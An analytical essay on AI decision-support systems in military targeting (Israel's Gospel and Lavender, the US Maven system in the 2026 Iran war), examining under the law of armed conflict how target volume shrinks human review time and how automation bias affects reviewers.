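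The duty does not require certainty. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) explains that a force need not own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, but must use the most effective means reasonably available. If in doubt, it must get more information before attacking, and it may not bomb on mere suspicion. In *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, Nasu (2025) adds that attacking near civilians does not by itself prove that a force did less than was feasible. An investigator has to ask what the staff knew and could have found out at the time.

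A headquarters may have little time to check each target because it chose to attack so many. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Quéguiner argues that this duty has legal force of its own and applies before any attack begins. If so, a commander arguably breaks the law by setting a pace too fast for staff to check their targets. The commander could reply that the pace was a military necessity.

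When targets appear suddenly, Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis using criteria set in advance, as long as it still allows practical precautions. He cites a Human Rights Watch investigation of the 2003 Iraq war, which found that US estimates of civilian harm usually worked fairly well for pre-planned targets and much less well for emerging ones. This finding gives the first three premises some support from a real war, although the two groups of targets probably differed in more than the time available.

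Article 57 does not support the fourth premise in the same way. Quéguiner writes that if time has passed between planning and attack, the attackers must update their information in case the target has changed. Just Security applies this kind of reasoning to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, and finds the use of years-old data on a fixed site hard to reconcile with the requirement to do "everything feasible".

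People also have to stop an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty covers the people who carry out the attack as well as the planners. An aircrew that sees a red cross on a supposed command post must suspend the attack and ask for confirmation, and may not go ahead without it. In large operations, one crew can find it difficult to weigh the harm against the military advantage, since destroying a single bridge may bring little advantage unless others destroy the rest. But Quéguiner insists that a tank driver who sees civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least pause, whatever the orders.

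On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that a convoy they had already attacked several times was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, and called off all attacks when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. Quéguiner approves of the pause but thinks the planners may still be liable, because they should have had these doubts before the first attack. In the same war, a pilot noticed a church near a radar after launching a guided weapon and steered the weapon into the woods.

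Both interventions were possible because someone was still watching and could act. A cruise missile has no crew to notice a playground, so planners who choose one have to rely more on the checks before launch.

### Where control should sit

Some writers think the most important human decisions should come before any particular target is chosen. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human approval is the least reliable way to correct a system's errors. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. When one appears, they have to judge it by its movements, timing and behaviour. He argues that cues regular enough to guide a soldier can in principle go into a model, and that without such cues the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Either way, a more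 cautious rule for opening fire lets more attackers through, and a looser one kills more innocent drivers. Santoro wants senior people to decide that trade-off in advance, in doctrine and rules of engagement, while operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

Hepworth and colleagues also want to move the human role up the hierarchy, from control to command. They think "control" implies micromanaging machines. Many Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to work out how to proceed.

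The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns support Santoro's distrust of last-minute decisions. But his argument is about operators who are under extreme time pressure and have no more information than the system, whereas a crew that sees a bus pull into the depot's yard has more. Rules about acceptable risk also cannot show whether these sheds hold rockets. And people can get the rules wrong even when they have plenty of time, as they did with the Patriot's missile criteria.

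Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise another difficulty with Roorda's view that commanders can control an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if nobody takes part in the engagement. They agree that a person can control something from far away and well in advance. But the commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law on that battlefield and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure can require this understanding without ensuring that the commander has it.

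Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, takes nearly the opposite view and wants a human to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. One reason is factual, since the law defines a military target by the circumstances at the time, and a person who decides shortly before the attack is better placed to know them than one who decided a week earlier. Another reason is moral. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, treats letting a machine decide to kill a person as crossing a moral line, and warns that talk of "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are deciding.

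Evidence on how often targets change can test the factual reason, which challenges the fourth premise. Error rates cannot settle the moral reason, because someone who holds it could accept that a machine would make fewer mistakes and still object. But having a human decide at the last moment does little to guarantee a good decision, since the captain of the USS Vincennes made such a decision in 1988 when he mistakenly had an Iranian airliner shot down.

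Selection itself raises a different objection, because it involves so many people that perhaps nobody really decides, even though each may act reasonably. The analyst expects the lawyer to catch mistakes, the lawyer relies on the analyst's facts, and the commander approves a list that both have cleared. Article 36 accepts that the necessary information can come from many people and machines, but says that it must "coalesce" at some point for somebody to make an informed judgement.

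Quéguiner answers that each link in the chain carries its own liability. Intelligence services are liable for unreliable information, and commanders for bad decisions based on good information. That helps assign blame afterwards, but preventing a mistake depends more on whether the reviewers work independently. Suppose three reviewers each miss one wrong target in five. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one in 125. If they all read the same folder and it contains the mistake, they may all miss it every time. Just Security makes this point about Minab, where a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have revealed the error.

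Software can create the reverse problem by merging steps. The ICRC's 2024 paper, drawing on research by Arthur Holland Michel, warns that a system may combine several analyses that used to involve separate people into one proposal. The user who approves or rejects it may then just be deciding whether to trust the system. It is clear who decided, but that person may not have been able to examine much.

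The most direct objection to the second premise is that decision-support systems shape what reviewers see before they judge it. If a summary leaves out a playground beside a depot, reading the summary for an hour instead of a minute will not reveal the playground, and may make the reviewer feel more confident. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and may constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They base this on Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023.

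The form of the information can also matter. The law requires commanders to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Dorsey worries that software will encourage them to treat this judgement as a calculation, as some already do with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War, so it did not begin with AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection may gradually fall as states accept statistical outputs in place of legal judgement.

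People filtered information for commanders long before software did, and a human summary can also leave out a playground. The ICRC thinks well-designed tools could help, for instance by tracking where civilians are or recognising protective emblems. The objection is therefore strongest when reviewers have no other way to see the target. Article 36 now wants rules to stop AI systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. The ICRC tells users to check outputs against other intelligence, and suggests that forces deliberately slow down at certain points, a practice known as "tactical patience". Both take staff time for every target, so the more targets a force's software proposes, the harder this advice is to follow.

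## How the number of targets reduces the time spent on each

The third premise, that people do the scrutiny they have time to do, depends partly on how many targets they have to check. The average is easy to work out:

> staff time per target = reviewers × hours each one works ÷ targets

Suppose 12 analysts each spend ten hours a day vetting targets like the four sheds. If each check takes 30 minutes, they can complete 240 a day. If 300 nominations arrive each day, the queue grows by 60 a day and reaches 600 after ten days, which is two and a half days' work. The analysts can stop the queue from growing by cutting each check to 24 minutes. If new software raises the number of nominations to 3,000 a day, they have to cut each check to 2.4 minutes.

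This calculation does not depend on how long the sheds will stay in place. An analyst may have a year before anyone needs to attack them, but at 3,000 nominations a day, the analyst also has 249 other folders to clear that day.

A commander can also add analysts, turn nominations away or let the queue grow. The evidence in a folder gets older while the folder waits, but a growing queue is a visible sign that reviewers can't keep up. Rushed reviews can be harder to notice, because a two-minute check and a 30-minute check may leave the same approval on the record.

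The average is misleading if many people work on the early steps and few on the late ones. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a three-star commander usually approves US targets. A commander who had to approve 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have 43 seconds for each, however many analysts had worked on the folders. The commander would have to delegate, approve whole lists or rely on other people's checks.

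### The Gospel

In 2021 an Israeli officer writing as "Brigadier General Y.S." published *The Human-Machine Team*, a book that described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book proposed software that could produce tens of thousands of targets, while people would still decide whether to attack them. If the software speeds up only the finding, approval becomes a tighter bottleneck.

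Unit 8200 also developed the Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew), which merges data from many sources and suggests possible targets, such as buildings and rocket launchers, to an analyst. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days (Brumfiel, 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*). On those figures, the software is 50 to 120 times as fast as the officers.

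At their old rate, the officers spent 60 to 120 person-days on each target, including finding it. If the same 20 officers examined the software's 200 suggestions as they came in, they would have about one person-day for each. That is far less time, but still enough to read a folder closely and follow up a doubt. So at the rate Mimran described, careful review was still possible with the Gospel.

Israel's military reported striking more than 22,000 targets in Gaza between the start of the war in October 2023 and mid-December, an average of over 300 a day and more than twice the daily rate of its 2021 conflict there. Twenty officers working ten hours a day would have 40 minutes for each of 300 targets. Israel presumably had more than 20 officers reviewing targets, and it is unclear how many of the 22,000 came from the Gospel. The system supplied about 200 of 1,500 targets in 2021.

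The pace of the strikes also used up the targets officers had already prepared. Israel began the war with years of intelligence on addresses, tunnels and other sites. The Israeli news site Ynet, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that the military turned to the Gospel for hundreds of new targets as this stock ran down. Any force that strikes targets faster than it prepares them will eventually run out. For example, with 5,000 prepared targets, 400 strikes a day and 100 new targets a day, the stock lasts less than 17 days. The force must then slow its strikes or spend less time preparing each new target.

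The Gospel's training may have added to the reviewers' work. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US policy group, studied the system's use in 2021 and found that the military had trained it on many examples of targets but not on things that analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had not kept those records. A system trained this way is likely to suggest more targets that reviewers should reject. Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president for policy, hoped that the developers had since corrected this.

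Mimran expected that officers under pressure would find it easier to accept the machine's recommendations. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, argued that faster target production leaves reviewers less and less room for judgement. Both were describing likely effects, while the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine gave accounts of their own use of another system, Lavender.

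### Twenty seconds for each name

Lavender deals with people, whereas the Gospel deals mostly with places and equipment. According to the officers, the program learned the traits of known militants, such as their communication patterns, and searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

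In earlier wars, the Israeli army reserved attacks on named people in their homes for senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's role, find the address and establish when the person was there. Officers could manage this for a few dozen people. After the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, whatever their rank.

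About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists wholesale. They no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the program had picked someone. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, for instance by listening to a voice, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women.

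The table shows how long analysts would take to check all 37,000 names if each worked ten hours a day. The staff numbers are illustrative.

| Time per name | Person-hours for the list | With 20 analysts | With 200 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 day | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 93 days | 9 days |

Checking every name for half an hour would have taken a lot of staff time, but it was possible. The army was under no urgent deadline, since according to the officers it chose to attack these men at home, where they were easier to find, rather than while they were fighting. One officer who defended the practice said that there is no time in war to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. The second reason is about priorities, since the army could have had more time for each name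 if it had assigned more people or attacked fewer targets.

The officers said that intelligence staff did spend time verifying senior commanders. That makes sense if the aim is to use skilled people on the most valuable targets, but mistaken identity is probably more likely among junior operatives, who got the shortest checks. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war and did not know who they were.

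If 10% of the list was wrong, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though with a sample of 300, for example, chance alone could put the true number between about 2,400 and 5,000. The list also kept changing. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when too few met the usual threshold. Lowering the threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. It gave the reviewers more names to check and probably raised the share that were wrong, so the 90% accuracy found in the original sample would no longer apply.

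A sample also shows only the rate of errors, such as about one name in ten, so somebody still has to find out which names are wrong. Checking for a man's voice could catch only the women on the list. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and all of them would pass the voice check.

Suppose, as a guess, that a half-hour check would have caught half of the 3,700 mistakes. Analysts would have spent 18,500 hours to take 1,850 people off the list, or ten hours per person. Every ten hours would have saved more than one life, since the army was bombing these people in their family homes.

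The same officers said the army also saved time on estimating civilian harm. In the first weeks of the war, it set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on any junior militant, and officers did not weigh each case separately. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again.

### Alerts from Where's Daddy

To determine when to strike people on Lavender's list, officers entered their names into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered the family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

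The alert created a short deadline, but officers could have checked whether a man was really a militant at any time after Lavender marked him, while his name was in the tracking program. Only the checks on whether he was still at home and who was with him had to wait until the last minutes. +972 Magazine reports that officers did not always confirm he was still there, and that bombs sometimes hit a house when the intended target was elsewhere.

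The tracking programs also made it easy to create more review work than anyone could do. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Checking them at half an hour each would have taken 600 hours. He later thought that adding them was a serious decision for someone at his level to have made.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) reject this account in a statement last updated in October 2026. They describe Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence and the Gospel as a tool that suggests where an analyst might look. Under their rules, an analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion from the Gospel, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment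 of the civilian harm and the military advantage. Being in Lavender is not enough under these rules to make someone a target.

The IDF also say that the tools make analysis more accurate by giving analysts more of the relevant information. In the Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, they also said that the tools had reduced civilian harm.

The magazine's account should be read with caution. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. The figure of 20 seconds is one man's description of his own work. The dates are also hard to reconcile. The officers said the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, not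 the number attacked. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths of all kinds in the first six weeks.

In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said that staff then set a threshold on the ranking, and stressed that people made the final decisions.

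The dispute is partly about whether the IDF suspended its own rules in the first weeks of the war, which quoting the rules cannot settle. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts, notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The most useful evidence would be how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected, but the IDF's statement includes no figures for either. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems.

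If the officers' account is right, the third premise failed badly in the first weeks of that war, because the army had days or weeks to check each name but allotted only seconds. The officers said that by the time the investigation appeared in April 2024, the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure.

### From the Scarlet Dragon exercises to Iran

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven targeting software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers and software developers practised every step from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulations and later with live rounds. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images and the system sent the data to a Marine missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000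 targets* reports that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in that exercise and less than a minute a few years later.

A faster transfer does not necessarily shorten the review. If the 12 hours were spent converting files and waiting for replies, cutting them took no time from reviewing the tank. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, gives another example in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. In the 2026 war, AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This made the crews safer without taking time from anyone checking a target.

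Cuts in staff are more of a concern. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a cell of roughly 20 people in the exercises matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If a second person had to confirm each decision, both would have 36 seconds.

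The comparison with 2003 is about efficiency, and General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became. A team judged that way has little reason to make checks longer. But the exercises also let soldiers notice that an algorithm performed less well as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

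Kurilla later led US Central Command and brought parts of Maven with him. Admiral Brad Cooper was leading the command by the time the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The daily averages in this table are the official totals divided by the number of days.

| Period of the Iran war | Targets US forces struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |
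| First 13 days | about 6,000 | about 460 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 340 |

The second and third totals come from two editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), the later dated 6 April. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what US forces could have managed before Maven. The Arms Control Association gives a partial breakdown from the White House, with more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base.

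Officials at the US agency for satellite and map intelligence claimed that image recognition had raised the number of targets US forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had then raised it to 5,000. The claim was reported by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which summarised an extract from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. At 5,000 targets a day, a cell with 20 posts filled around the clock would have less than six minutes of one person's time for each target.

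None of these totals measures how long anyone looked at a target in Iran. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first day's strikes followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against those targets. A force can strike 1,000 targets in a day after reviewing each one carefully, if it did the reviewing earlier. For example, 20 people working on 1,000 targets for 125 eight-hour days would have 20 hours for each.

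It is unclear how much of the list had such a history. A person familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that staff had added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. Three people who knew how the US military vets targets said that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the speed and scale of the operation. Another person thought that the volume of targets and data could have overwhelmed the analysts. The military was sending in more analysts to vet targets as conditions changed.

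Rechecking an old folder takes much less work than building a new one. At 30 minutes each, rechecking 1,000 folders takes 500 hours, which 20 analysts could do in two and a half ten-hour days. In a campaign planned for months, commanders could probably have found that time before the first strike. Finding it would have been harder once the war had started and hundreds of new targets were going through the system every day.

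The Post also quotes the Israeli military as saying that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. By 11 March, US forces had struck about 5,500 targets and Israel about 3,400, for a total of about 8,900. If "thousands of hours" means between 2,000 and 9,000 hours of staff time, the average is between 13 minutes and an hour per target. The phrase is too vague to support a much more precise estimate, and the hours may not include years of earlier work on the American target database.

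Cooper said that AI tools could cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds, but he did not say which processes. In an interview for O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, calls the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result, but he gives no figure. Without a record of how long reviews took, the American totals show only that reviewers were under high pressure.

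US forces, like Israel's, ran short of prepared targets. O'Connor cites a report that by July Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A commander in that position can accept having fewer targets or ask the staff for more. In Gaza, by B.'s account, the army asked for more and lowered the threshold.

### Whether analysts get more time to think

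Supporters of these systems argue that software does the tedious work and frees people to use their judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that before such software, his colleagues spent about 3% of their time analysing data and the other 97% assembling it.

In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unseen. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's pictures. Without software, nobody would look at most of this material. If a drone filmed children playing beside a possible target and nobody watched the video, a program that flagged it would give the analyst information to consider.

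But the argument is based on the share of each person's time spent on analysis and omits the number of people. The next table applies Cukor's percentage and the staff numbers from 2003 and from Scarlet Dragon to 1,000 targets in a day, assuming that every post is filled for 24 hours.

| | Large staff, before the software | Small staff, with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2,000 | 20 |
| Share of time spent on analysis | 3% | 100% |
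| Hours of analysis in a day | 1,440 | 480 |
| Analysis per target | 86 minutes | 29 minutes |

Even if software did all of the gathering, each target would get about a third as much human thought, because the share of time available for analysis rises 33-fold but the number of people falls 100-fold. If people worked 12-hour days instead of staffing posts around the clock, both results would halve and the ratio would stay the same.

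The comparison is only illustrative, because the figures come from different settings. Cukor was making a general remark and had not measured the 2003 cell. Some of that cell's 2,000 staff presumably had jobs other than analysis. The figure of 20 people comes from an exercise. The 1,000 targets come from the first day in Iran, and staff had prepared many of them in advance. People in a small cell also would not spend all their time on analysis.

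The usefulness of review time may also depend on how the evidence is presented. Half an hour with all the evidence on one map could be more useful than an hour and a half with scattered printouts. But gathering the evidence can also help. An analyst who has to fetch a photograph of the sheds from one system and a report on the lorries from another may notice that the photograph is three years older, which someone who sees both on the same screen may miss.

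CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour, because its interface lets people validate the AI's labels. But being able to check the labels does not mean that people have time to check them, or that they check them when they do have time.

There is little evidence about the effect on civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the software was introduced. The rise does not prove that the software was responsible, since the number and location of strikes can change at the same time. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that if AI copies the way staff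 already work, it can produce such errors faster. He also said that militaries do not get tools that would help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

A force that saves time with software can think longer about each target, manage with fewer people or attack more targets. Anthony King, a professor of defence studies at the University of Exeter, told Brumfiel that most modern militaries are shrinking and want technology to fill the gap, which suggests that they will use much of the time saved to manage with fewer people. The American figures, a cell of 20 in the exercises and 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, suggest the same.

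The lost time could be restored with fewer people than in 2003. In the example above, 60 people using the software would have 86 minutes for each target, the same as 2,000 people had without it. If they spent half their time on other work, 120 people would be enough.

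## Whether reviewers judge better when they have more time

Reviewing each target for 86 minutes instead of 29 is worth the extra staff only if reviewers find mistakes they would otherwise miss. The second premise, that less urgency makes real scrutiny possible, is obviously true in the weak sense that an analyst can open the original photographs of the sheds in an hour but not in ten seconds. But people do not always take the chance to judge better, and sometimes a longer look only makes them more confident in the same mistake.

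### Automation bias and confirmation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it erodes a person's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. It leads people to make errors of commission, where they act on wrong advice, such as approving the four sheds as a rocket depot because the software labels them as one, although the photographs show a playground. It also leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software raised no alarm, such as overlooking a playground it has not marked.

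*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest. It occurs even when no machine is involved. If lorries arrive at a group of sheds at night, an analyst who suspects the sheds hold rockets will see a sign of secrecy, while one who thinks they are a bakery will see a flour delivery.

Extra time can affect automation bias and confirmation bias differently because the mistaken belief has a different source in each. A reviewer with automation bias relies on the machine instead of forming a judgement, and more time at least gives them a chance to form one. A reviewer with confirmation bias already has a judgement and may use the time to look for evidence that supports it.

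Software can also reinforce a person's mistake when it happens to agree with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of doctors who judged the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis once the AI had agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

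People can also trust a machine too little and reject advice that is better than their own judgement, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. It can be hard to tell afterwards which bias affected a decision. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, blames automation bias for the Vincennes shootdown. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the crew rejected a correct output. The Pentagon's own account, in which the crew misread a correct altitude, sounds more like confirmation bias.

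### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's. Participants had ten seconds in the five easier rounds and seven in the five harder ones, and could never see the whole aircraft clearly. After answering, most received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

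Participants changed their answer in 23% of the cases in which they got advice. Half of the advice was right, so a change was not necessarily an error. Participants changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more heavily hidden aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to time.

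The practice rounds may be more informative about the effect of time. Participants had as long as they wanted, with nothing hiding the aircraft, and learned after each answer whether it was right. They still correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. Most participants lacked the skill for the task, and unlimited time did little to compensate for that.

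People with a moderate background in AI had an estimated 25% chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for people with the most. If the same holds for military reviewers, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more, though a survey of the public is weak evidence for that.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. During practice, the cadets got 77% right, compared with 52% for the other group.

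The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets also took the adviser's testing into account, switching nearly twice as often for one that had been tested extensively as for one still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

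Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms. Both figures are probably much too high. The cadets had 516 trials with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections, which is 89% of those 258. Cadets who got 77% right in practice would not have started with the wrong answer that often, so most of the "rejections" must have come from trials where the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

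Encouragingly, the experiment shows that people with suitable training can resist a machine's wrong advice even when they have only seconds to decide. But it does not show that the training was the reason, since cadets differ from other students in many ways and the public had three more years of exposure to AI between the two surveys. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an analyst looking at a screen full of labelled objects often sees the machine's answer first. Because the cadets answered first, the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

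The AI in these experiments was wrong half the time. Real targeting software should be right far more often, and that could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

### Unlimited time without the evidence

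Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) could think for as long as they liked. Each trial began with eight aerial pictures, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot told them it could be wrong, but not that it was choosing its answers at random.

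The first experiment had 135 participants and the second 423.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, participants who heard from a disagreeing robot did worse than chance. A machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's minds in 65.1% of cases, and a friendly humanoid was only slightly more persuasive. Participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

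The symbol was gone, so participants could use the extra time only to search their memory. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100, and those who were least sure were the most likely to defer to the adviser. Deferring to someone who seems more competent is reasonable when one is unsure, and participants had no way to find out that this adviser was useless. Holbrook and colleagues did not mean the task to resemble real military procedures, but a reviewer can be in a similar position if a program scores the sheds and the reviewer cannot examine the intelligence behind the score.

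### Experiments that vary the time

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts working in their own field. Twenty-eight pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. Each time, half of the images had a time limit.

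Without the AI, the specialists' estimates were less accurate under the time limit, so having more time did help. The AI made the estimates more accurate overall and reduced the accuracy lost to hurrying. But in about 7% of the estimates made with its help, seeing the AI's answer led a specialist who had been right alone to switch to a wrong one. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that a common DNA test requires.

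The time limit did not make these switches more frequent, but with 28 people and 20 images, 7% is only about 39 switches, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Under the time limit, the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the specialists gave the AI's number more weight.

In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias and found that specialists were more likely to follow the AI when it came close to their own mistaken estimate. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, contrary to what they had expected, even though it increased reliance on the AI in general. A specialist with plenty of time may therefore rely less on the AI overall but be more likely to follow it when it supports their mistake. In other fields, time pressure made criminal investigators rely more on what they already believed, but had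 no significant effect on confirmation bias in software testers.

Earlier studies of automation bias disagree too. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treated time as something people need to move away from an AI's answer, and according to the 2026 pathology paper, people with less time did stay closer to that answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to drop their own first decision and accept the AI's. The two findings may be compatible if people need time to move away from whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

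In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision resisted wrong AI advice more often, but they also rejected correct advice more often. The researchers did not set the decision time, so harder cases or more sceptical participants could explain part of this. If the extra time did cause the pattern, it made people less likely to follow AI advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice, though that difference was not statistically significant.

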